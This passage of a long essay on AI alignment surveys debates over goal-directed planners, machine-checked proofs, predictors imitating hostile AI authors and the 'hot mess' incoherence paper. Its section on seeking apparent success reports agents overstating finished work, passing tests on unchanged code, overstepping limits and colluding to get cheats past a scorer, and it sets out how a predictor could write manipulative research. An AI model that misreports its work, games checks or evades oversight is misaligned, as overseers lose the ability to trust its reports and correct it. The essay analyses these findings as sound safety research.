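Rohin Shah took a position between them in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that if a system only states its plans, a plan that leads to extinction has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. Shah didn't think this solved the problem, but he thought it raised the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal. He saw a fair chance that this level would be high enough for people to get the help they need before systems reach it. Yudkowsky replied that the instructions for building molecular machines, for example, might run to megabytes of detail about where to place trillions of atoms, and no human could check what all of them were for.

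### Ngo's case for understanding much and pursuing little

Ngo accepted that a sufficiently capable planner would be dangerous. But he thinks people may first be able to build systems that understand the world much better than humans do while being much less inclined or able to pursue goals in it. He thinks such systems could do a lot of useful work, including alignment research.

One of Ngo's reasons is that training shapes what a system can do. A system that has mostly learned to make predictions would by default lack many of the mechanisms that people use to pursue goals. In 2021, GPT-3 could do some reasoning but showed very little agency. Ngo also imagined a system trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the data but forget what it was doing if someone ran it for a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term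 memory.

He also thinks humans are a misleading example because their intelligence and ambition developed together, in ancestors who had to survive in a harsh environment and did better if they gained power over others. Evolution did very little to make people good at science, so a machine that does science as well as Einstein might be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

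Yudkowsky replied that the two abilities have more in common than they seem to. A system trained to drive red cars very well would not be hopeless at driving blue ones. People who don't know what mathematics, science and manipulation have in common will overestimate how far a system can go in one without the others. Ngo accepted the point but saw an opposite bias as well, since people tend to lump different abilities together when they don't know how they work.

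Ngo suggested limiting the system to a short outline of a plan. Yudkowsky argued that the danger depends on how much work it takes to come up with the plan, not on how long the plan is. For example, he said he could easily write a safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Ngo then suggested that training might produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a designer of molecular machines that spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

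Neither of them had much evidence. Yudkowsky said several times that he didn't know how to convey the reasons for his view. Ngo, commenting later on Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, took this as a sign that Yudkowsky didn't understand the ideas well enough to be so confident. This is a fair criticism of his confidence, though people often know things they explain badly.

### Putting chess in place of cancer

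In his sharpest reply, a comment on Raemon's post, Ngo asks readers to go through the whole argument and replace "cure cancer" with something else. His suggestions range from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, with writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company in between.

The argument clearly fails for chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without seeking power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy. But the argument is worded the same way in every case, so something else must determine which tasks are dangerous. Raemon's post doesn't say what that is or why the cancer task is one of them.

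One of several readers who tried to fill the gap suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is connected to the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting a large company are both hard, but starting the company involves far more interaction with the world. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the threshold should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

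Others argued that even chess is unsafe. A sufficiently powerful system with no aim except to beat a grandmaster might seize extra computers to check its moves, or drug its opponent. Ngo replied that a very powerful agent will do undesirable things with almost any task, so the example is little evidence about the tasks themselves. He asked how agentic the *first* system able to do each task has to be. Humans took over the world long before any of them could solve the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution made them better suited to the first task. AI systems might acquire these abilities in the opposite order.

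For an operator, the most useful answer is that the danger depends on what the system can output. A chess program can choose only legal moves, none of which drugs the opponent, so the plans for gaining power that Wentworth describes aren't available to it. The same would be true of a system that could output only mathematical proofs. But a plan to cure cancer consists of instructions to people, and nobody knows how to define a set of instructions that includes the cures and leaves out the harmful plans. Ngo's test therefore shows that Wentworth's argument is incomplete, but not that asking for a cure for cancer is safe.

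### How a proof checker works

Yudkowsky had already named mathematics as the most favourable case. He told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem somewhat beyond human reach would save the world, developers would have a plausible though not certain way to save it. They could try to build a fairly shallow system that finds the proof by combining a vast number of memorised patterns with a deep search. Yudkowsky considers science harder partly because people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, while a machine can check a proof, as Ngo correctly guessed. Yudkowsky added that a scientific system also has to model the real world and often plan experiments in it.

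Most of the recent results used Lean, a proof checker and programming language in which people can write both mathematical statements and their proofs. Lean treats each statement as a *type*, an exact description of what counts as a proof of it, and each proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every number is a function that takes any number and returns a proof for that number.

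A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that every part of the finished object has the right type. This check is mechanical and doesn't require guessing what the author meant or filling in steps the author considered obvious.

Hardly anyone writes these objects by hand. People use short commands, such as one that simplifies an expression, and Lean builds the object from them. The commands may have bugs, and a language model may have written them, but a sound kernel will reject any false step they produce. Programmers have also written several independent kernels, so a mistake in one is unlikely to go unnoticed.

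An author can still cheat by assuming what they were supposed to prove. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for any missing proof, and it also lets authors add new axioms. Lean can expose both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. A tool called comparator automates this inspection. Given a statement the user trusts and a solution the user doesn't, it checks that the solution proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms.

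What the user gets from all this is very strong assurance that the theorem, as formally stated, follows from the axioms. The checker can't tell whether the statement says what its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, and writes:

*For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2.*

This looks right, but it allows p and q to be the same prime. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is then enough, and Lean will accept it. Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for whole numbers from zero upwards, so a statement involving subtraction may not mean what it appears to mean. An operator who samples proofs until one passes could easily receive a proof of the wrong theorem, because the wrong theorem is often easier to prove.

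The human therefore only has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. For the valve, however, most of the difficulty is in getting the statement right. An engineer could ask for a proof that the valve opens at a certain pressure at every temperature up to 200 degrees, but the proof would be about a mathematical model of the valve. If the model left out that the alloy expands more than its housing, the theorem would be true and the valve would still jam. Nobody can yet write "this plan cures cancer and harms no one" as a formal statement.

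### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to produce machine-checked proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier-Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow sometimes give infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean, "which all but guarantees its correctness". According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the subject with Levent Alpöge, also had Lean-verified proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists other such results, including a sharp bound in Ehrhart's volume conjecture and a new lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers.

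On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a known series of exceptions. This has precise consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than humans had ever written.

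No one could have judged that by reading it, but within a day a group of independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers and found every step valid. In their joint statement, the mathematicians vouched for both the proof and the formal version of the hypothesis (Faisal, 2026, *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*). A machine can check the proof by itself, but people are still needed to judge whether the formal version matches the hypothesis. That is easier here because the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once the zeta function has been defined.

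The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the startup's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. Human experts have since worked through and understood the argument, which also has a Lean certificate.

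Then, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs have Lean versions.

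People gave these systems different amounts of guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a human expert, guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt with much less guidance, in which a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but found a better lower bound on the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis.

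If the checker is sound and the theorem is stated correctly, a proof that passes establishes the theorem whatever its author's goals were. If Claude had been trying to mislead everyone, it could have hidden a false step somewhere in 17 million lines, but the checkers would have rejected the proof. Mathematics is one field where an operator can safely accept an answer that no human could have found or followed, as Yudkowsky had allowed. The results also support Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge and Claude reached a proof by working on the mathematics. One reader who disputed his test had explained such cases by arguing that a system with enough resources for a problem has no need to look for more, and Anthropic had given Claude a great deal of computing power.

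The checks on the proof are not evidence of whether the systems had goals, because the proof would have passed whatever those goals were. Yudkowsky had imagined a narrow theorem-prover, and Ngo a mind that might understand only mathematics, but Claude is a general-purpose assistant that has been through post-training. Anthropic reports that in the August attempt, Claude volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. One would hope for this from a helpful assistant, but it doesn't show that the system has no aims.

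A proof checker also examines only the proof, not what else the system did during three days of searching, such as whether it used computers it wasn't supposed to use. Even the file can do more than state a proof, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. People therefore need to check proofs from an untrusted source in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what those programs can reach.

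## The view that a generator does not stay free of goals

An assistant such as Claude is first trained to predict text and then post-trained. Goals could enter at either stage. A model that predicts text may imitate an author who has goals, and post-training may reward the model for pursuing goals itself. Both possibilities could weaken the case for steering by rejection, which depends on nothing in the generator working to get bad outputs accepted.

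### Predicting an author who has goals

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how a pure predictor could become dangerous. The researchers consider careful prompting of a pure predictor the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a language model, but they worry about operators who ask it for too much.

They compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show next. The camera corresponds to the process that collects text from the internet and turns it into training data. To predict that text well, a model needs some picture of the world that produced it, including who writes what and why. A prompt then works as evidence about that world, and the model continues it as if it were a real document.

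Operators can use this to get better work. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a GPT-3.5 model wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading also labeled the document a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote a report presented as a solution.

The quality of a document is evidence about who wrote it. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Similarly, to a model trained on text from late 2026, a new proof of a famous conjecture would suggest an AI author. So if an operator asks for research far beyond what people have managed, the model may infer that a powerful AI wrote it and generate what that AI would be likely to write. If the inferred AI is hostile, the research might be designed to manipulate its readers.

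For this to happen, the predictor only needs to understand that hostile AIs could exist and what they might try. It doesn't have to be hostile or superintelligent itself, or to have seen a hostile AI's writing. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person of ordinary intelligence who is trying to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would, and nobody should take advice from such a person.

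The chance that the model imitates a hostile AI depends heavily on the request, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would certainly have produced the document in the prompt. If humans had a 1 in 100 chance of producing it, the model should assign about a 1% chance that the AI did. If humans had only a one in a million chance, that rises to about 99%. Resampling would then help little, because nearly every draw would imitate the AI, which would be trying to write something the reader would accept.

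The argument requires the model to be a predictor of the world rather than, for example, a loose collection of rules of thumb. The model must also treat the prompt as a real document, not as fiction or an obvious prompt. It must assign a higher probability to a hostile AI than to a human breakthrough, and be capable enough to write text that manipulates people. Hubinger and colleagues assume that reading such text is always fatal, which is very cautious, since they accept that the model would imitate a superintelligence imperfectly.

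Their direct evidence is slight. A GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and then named "an AI writer" as the author. But this model had already been through some post-training, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe how a predictor could start steering events without imitating anyone. If a model forecasts that a share price will fall, investors may sell and make it fall. *Cyborgism* had argued that pretraining never rewards this kind of steering, because a base model's predictions don't change the text it learns from. But for the same reason, pretraining never teaches a model to ignore its own influence. A model that looked for self-fulfilling forecasts would be choosing its outputs for their effects.

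### Remedies that change who the author could be

Most of the remedies try to make a human author more plausible. An operator could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting the work of safety researchers who survive a nuclear war and keep working for years with no risk of anyone building an AI. But if a hostile superintelligence already existed, it could have faked the news of the war. So the operator can't reduce the probability of an AI author below the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing.

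Training only on older text would reduce that chance, but it would also discard useful data. Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model never learns to predict an AI author. That could fail if some AI text remained, or if the model inferred that a hostile AI could get humans to write for it.

The operator could also divide a project into many small requests, each for only as much progress as humans could plausibly make. These have to run separately, because feeding one answer into the next prompt would make a year of research seem to appear overnight, which looks even less like human work. If each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a hostile AI, the operator can expect, on average, one such output per thousand runs.

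Hubinger and colleagues doubted that accepting only machine-checkable proofs would help much, because people can't formally verify most of what they want from a powerful AI. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 show how much this approach can achieve, but only in mathematics.

The remaining remedy is to ask the system for less. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit of safe prompting at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. A plan that no human could have devised would exceed that limit. They hope that work below it would be enough to help align the more powerful systems that come next.

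### How post-training forms a character

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what post-training produces. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims.

Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to switch to Bob when asked about them. This would mislead the user, even though Bob doesn't know about the Olympics and Alice never answers. So a system can behave as if it had a goal that none of its characters has.

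The Assistant's own values may also come from the training text. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), post-training builds the Assistant character from fragments of many speakers, so it may inherit values that its developers never intended. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants pick up traits from human characters they resemble, even when the extra training consists only of third-person stories. The Assistant character isn't entirely stable either. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted from it while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress.

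Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In their prompts, a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, one the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. The message stops just before the user reports the result. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each result a probability of about 50%. The post-trained version favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant liked.

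In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated this test on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 prompts that each paired a harmless task with a harmful one. The base models showed almost no bias. The post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless side about 83%, but Llama 3.1 8B gave it only about 54%.

Nguyen also followed two versions of OLMo, an open model family, through post-training. In the Instruct version, the bias appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The Think version went through the same kinds of training but never acquired the bias, probably because its pairs compared reasoning, while the Instruct version's compared chat answers. So post-training can create a preference that extends beyond the Assistant's own lines,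 depending on the training data. But predicting a coin flip in a biased way is still very different from acting to bring about a result.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models also respond differently to their own writing. These models were much more confident about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, and they tended to settle on a topic before writing the first word of an answer. The base models they tested did neither. Asvin G. and Lindsey see this as a shift from simulating a character towards treating the outputs as the model's own actions. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, because even a base model becomes more confident after a run of unsurprising text.

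On the other hand, post-trained models often behave like base models outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A shoggoth with goals of its own would presumably show them more often outside the chat format.

### Measuring whether a model pursues goals

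*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracked how often OLMo-3 showed instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which are useful for almost any final goal. On 76 tasks, the rate was 25% after training on example answers and 38% after DPO. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning but was below 25% in the finished model, so more reinforcement learning doesn't always increase this behaviour. The rise from 25% to 38% amounts to only ten tasks, and the comparison doesn't include the base model.

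It is also hard to separate pursuing a goal from being able to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail because it lacks ability, even if it is pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, corrected for this with the measure

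GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Here R is the agent's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the agent could reach by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the agent's measuring skills would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each skill separately. Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 fell short of 1, even on tasks with no more than five blocks. The models often took too few measurements, and encouraging them to try harder helped only a little. All eight had been post-trained, so post-training had not made them single-minded. But these models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues did not compare them with base models.

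### Seeking apparent success

Developers want AI that finishes long jobs. The main reply to Shah was that training for results favours systems with goals. If a training task takes 200 steps and the reward depends on the result, a run that stops at step 50 gets no reward. But if the grader can't tell a finished job from one that only looks finished, training reinforces the behaviour that produces either one.

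Ryan Greenblatt thinks this has already happened. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult projects, the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it replied that it hadn't.

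Another agent ran a script to set up some computers, saw it fail, and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt also tried letting an agent stop only after it had output a sentence promising that the work was complete, but it sometimes output the sentence when the work was unfinished.

Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it comes mostly from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training rather than from one coherent goal. He suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the difficult parts without mentioning it. He doesn't think the models were intentionally sabotaging their work, and they usually told the truth when he asked the right question.

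This case falls between a generator without goals and one with coherent goals. Nothing suggests that the model that left the old code in place had a plan for the next day's work, but the tests couldn't detect its failure. If training rewards passing a check, errors can become concentrated where the check is weak, even when the model has no lasting goal.

Greenblatt acknowledges that this is uncertain. His evidence is mostly his own experience, on tasks that are harder and less closely supervised than most people's. In many cases he couldn't tell a bad motive from a lack of ability. He gives about a 70% chance that these problems will be much smaller within a year, and about 45% that they will almost disappear. However, he expects similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but the first AI's report sometimes misled the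 reviewer too.

The independent evaluator METR (2026) similarly found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found OpenAI agents working together for days to get cheats past a scorer, behaviour very unlike that of a generator that just continues text.

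### Keeping the base model as it is

An operator can avoid goals acquired in post-training by skipping that stage and using a base model. Results from Nguyen and from Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this works, at least for the preferences and self-recognition they measured. Base models may also be better at predicting people, which is what Hubinger and colleagues want a predictor to do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison.

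But a base model can still imitate an author who has goals. Hubinger and colleagues had this kind of predictor in mind, so an operator who keeps a base model would still have to limit what they ask it for.

A base model is also less useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes base models as having a great deal of ability that takes a lot of work to bring out, because they naturally continue text rather than answer questions. When Hubinger and colleagues tried the base version of GPT-3 at temperature zero, it produced a lot of repetition and memorised text. Naming the Alignment Research Center in the prompt's heading didn't seem to improve its answer. Base versions of the largest recent Qwen models aren't available.

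An operator with a good check can make up some of the difference by drawing more samples. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how much, because they disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

The longer the job, the more samples an operator must draw to get a good one. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. Only about one complete attempt in 28,500 would be free of mistakes. With a 99.9% success rate per step, about 82% of attempts would be. The operator could still use the base model by checking every step and redrawing the bad ones, as janus did with paragraphs in Loom, but would then have to judge 200 steps correctly. A company that can buy an agent to do the whole job has a strong reason to do that instead.

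### Where the three views disagree

The three views differ on five factual points:

1. *Whether errors vary from draw to draw.* janus's method works best if they do, because a fresh draw then often removes a mistake. If post-training has taught a model a particular shortcut, the same mistake may come back every time.
2. *How much an imperfect check achieves.* Christiano expects checking to be much easier than producing the work in almost every field. Yudkowsky thinks it fails for the plans that matter most.
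3. *What selection does to outputs.* If choosing whatever passes a check is enough to favour outputs that exploit its weaknesses, a generator without goals can produce the kind of failures that Greenblatt describes.
4. *What pretrained models know about being tested.* *Cyborgism* relied on base models having no information about their circumstances beyond the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a capable predictor might work out that it was reading a prompt.
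5. *Whether the operator can reject an output before it takes effect.* An engineer can read a valve design before building anything, but when an agent deletes a file, the output is already an action.

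## Are the errors of language models random or consistent?

If an engineer rejects an AI system's valve design and asks for another, the new design helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. Asking again therefore works when the system's errors vary between attempts, but not when it fails on the same jobs every time. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to find out which of these patterns language models follow more closely.

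### The hot mess theory

The usual story of a superintelligent system taking over the world assumes that the system is very capable and that it relentlessly pursues one goal. In March 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned the second assumption in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposed that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. Humans, for example, seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they change their minds, want incompatible things and sabotage their own plans.

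He tested this by asking 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 entities: AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing what he was testing. Within each category of living creatures, organisations and AI models, the raters tended to rank the more intelligent ones as less coherent. They also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

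Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and it is weak evidence. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been judging different qualities. Intelligent behaviour can also look incoherent to people who don't understand it. He suggested that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but people can explain less of what crows do.

He had also ranked a thermostat among the most coherent and least intelligent things. A reader objected that such a simple device seems to pursue a goal only in the narrow conditions it was made for. For example, a thermostat with a candle under its sensor will let the room freeze.

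A less coherent system can still be more powerful, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. He suggested thinking of a system's effectiveness as its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8. One with an ability of 100 that applies only 40% has an effectiveness of 40, so it could do much more damage despite being less coherent.

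### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

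Error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Take a multiple-choice question with four options, of which A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error is the average squared distance from that, which makes each wrong choice count as 2 and each right choice as 0. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

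| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A 70% of the time, each other option 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Resampling can never correct the model that always picks B, but it works well for the model that is right 70% of the time, which has the highest error-incoherence of the three. So high error-incoherence isn't necessarily a bad sign. It may just mean that a model is usually right and doesn't make the same mistake in every sample.

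The same calculation distinguishes two valve generators that both produce faulty designs 10% of the time. A sound design scores 1 and a faulty one scores 0. The generator whose designs each have an independent 10% chance of a fault has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The generator that always fails on the same 10% of jobs has a variance and an error-incoherence of 0.

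### How Hägele and colleagues tested the models

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all recent models in the summer of 2025 that can write out their reasoning before they answer. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), and questions about how they would behave, for example if someone wanted to disconnect them. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, where the score depended on how many of a project's tests passed.

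Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each set. Some of the variance therefore came from changing the prompt, and an operator who keeps sampling from one prompt may see less variance. The frontier models usually gave a probability for every option instead of choosing one. The main results used a logarithmic version of the formula above, but the squared version showed the same pattern.

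The researchers also built an artificial test in which they knew the exact goal. They trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Then they let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured where it ended up.

### Longer attempts scatter more

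Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the attempt on every kind of task, whether they measured length in words of reasoning, an agent's actions or optimization steps. This was their most robust result.

Harder questions tend to take longer, so difficulty might have explained why longer reasoning came with more incoherent errors. To control for that, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more opportunity to go back and correct themselves.

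Model size had a mixed effect on error incoherence. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were more incoherent, because bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the errors of Llama 3 models didn't become more incoherent with size, even on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than model size did.

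In the bowl experiment, larger networks also reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Such a failure would not involve scheming, but it would still endanger people living near the plant.

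### Why averaging helps, and where it stops helping

If a model's errors vary, combining several attempts should cancel some of them out. For the average of E independent attempts,

Error = bias² + variance / E.

The model that is right 70% of the time has a bias² of 0.12 and a variance of 0.48, so a single attempt has an error of 0.60. Averaging four attempts reduces the error to 0.24, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.15, but no number of attempts can bring it below the bias² of 0.12. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the formula with o4-mini, drawing 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same.

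An operator who rejects bad outputs uses variance by sampling until a good output appears, rather than by averaging. That works for designing a valve, where averaging sixteen designs would make no sense. But the operator has to recognise a good output, which averaging doesn't require. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

They also explain what could make errors more consistent. Bias can arise because a model falls short of its training objective or because the objective itself differs from what the developers wanted. They believe the second problem was not serious in their own tasks. If the objective is wrong, though, a more capable model will pursue the wrong thing more reliably, and this bias will account for most of the remaining error as other errors shrink. The coding agents that Greenblatt caught overstating their work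 may be an example. If training rewarded them for making their work look finished, rejecting one output and sampling again may produce another that only looks finished.

### Objections to the word "incoherence"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objected mainly that the researchers had measured a ratio and then drawn conclusions about something else. Suppose a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is above 0.99, yet it hardly ever makes a mistake, and RobertM saw no reason to think that such a model couldn't pursue a goal contrary to human interests. By the same measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

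This objection is right that the ratio doesn't measure how often a model fails, or whether the model can carry out a long plan when it succeeds. A model could complete 99% of its plans without error and still make highly incoherent errors in the remaining 1%.

Variation does not always mean confusion. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, so a perfect rock-paper-scissors player would look very inconsistent from one game to the next. The same commenter uses language models for creative writing and considers a lack of variety a serious fault.

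The main result could have come out differently, although another commenter thought it was obvious. The commenter argued that people and machines make more mistakes on harder tasks, so mistakes make up more of the error. This treats every mistake as variance, but when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias under the formula. In the table above, the model that guesses at random makes more mistakes than the one that is right 70% of the time, but its error-incoherence is lower.

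RobertM also accused the researchers of emphasising the few cases in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM argued that in most experiments, size had no effect or made errors more consistent. For example, the errors of larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three settings in the comparison showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two were the 2023 opinion survey and the networks trained on the bowl. Only the third setting measured real language models, and its results were mixed.

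The bowl experiment is also an odd way to study hidden goals. The smaller networks had a large bias because they couldn't reach the bottom, not because they had a different target. RobertM argued that a lack of ability and a wrong aim can produce the same bias, but people usually mean only a wrong aim when they talk about misalignment.

The researchers had also argued from theory that incoherence is to be expected, because pursuing one fixed objective is only a tiny fraction of what a complex system could do. RobertM replied, with help from Claude, that writing grammatical English is also a tiny fraction of what such a system could do, yet language models do it all the time because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work for nearly every useful property, and that nobody knows whether they will first get models to optimise reliably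 or give them the right goal.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between longer and shorter attempts at the same multiple-choice question. A short argument may justify only one or two of the four options, while a long one can be made to support any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, not because the model becomes less coherent. This doubt about the cause is reasonable, but it matters less to an operator because the answers from longer attempts still vary more.

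### What the researchers conceded

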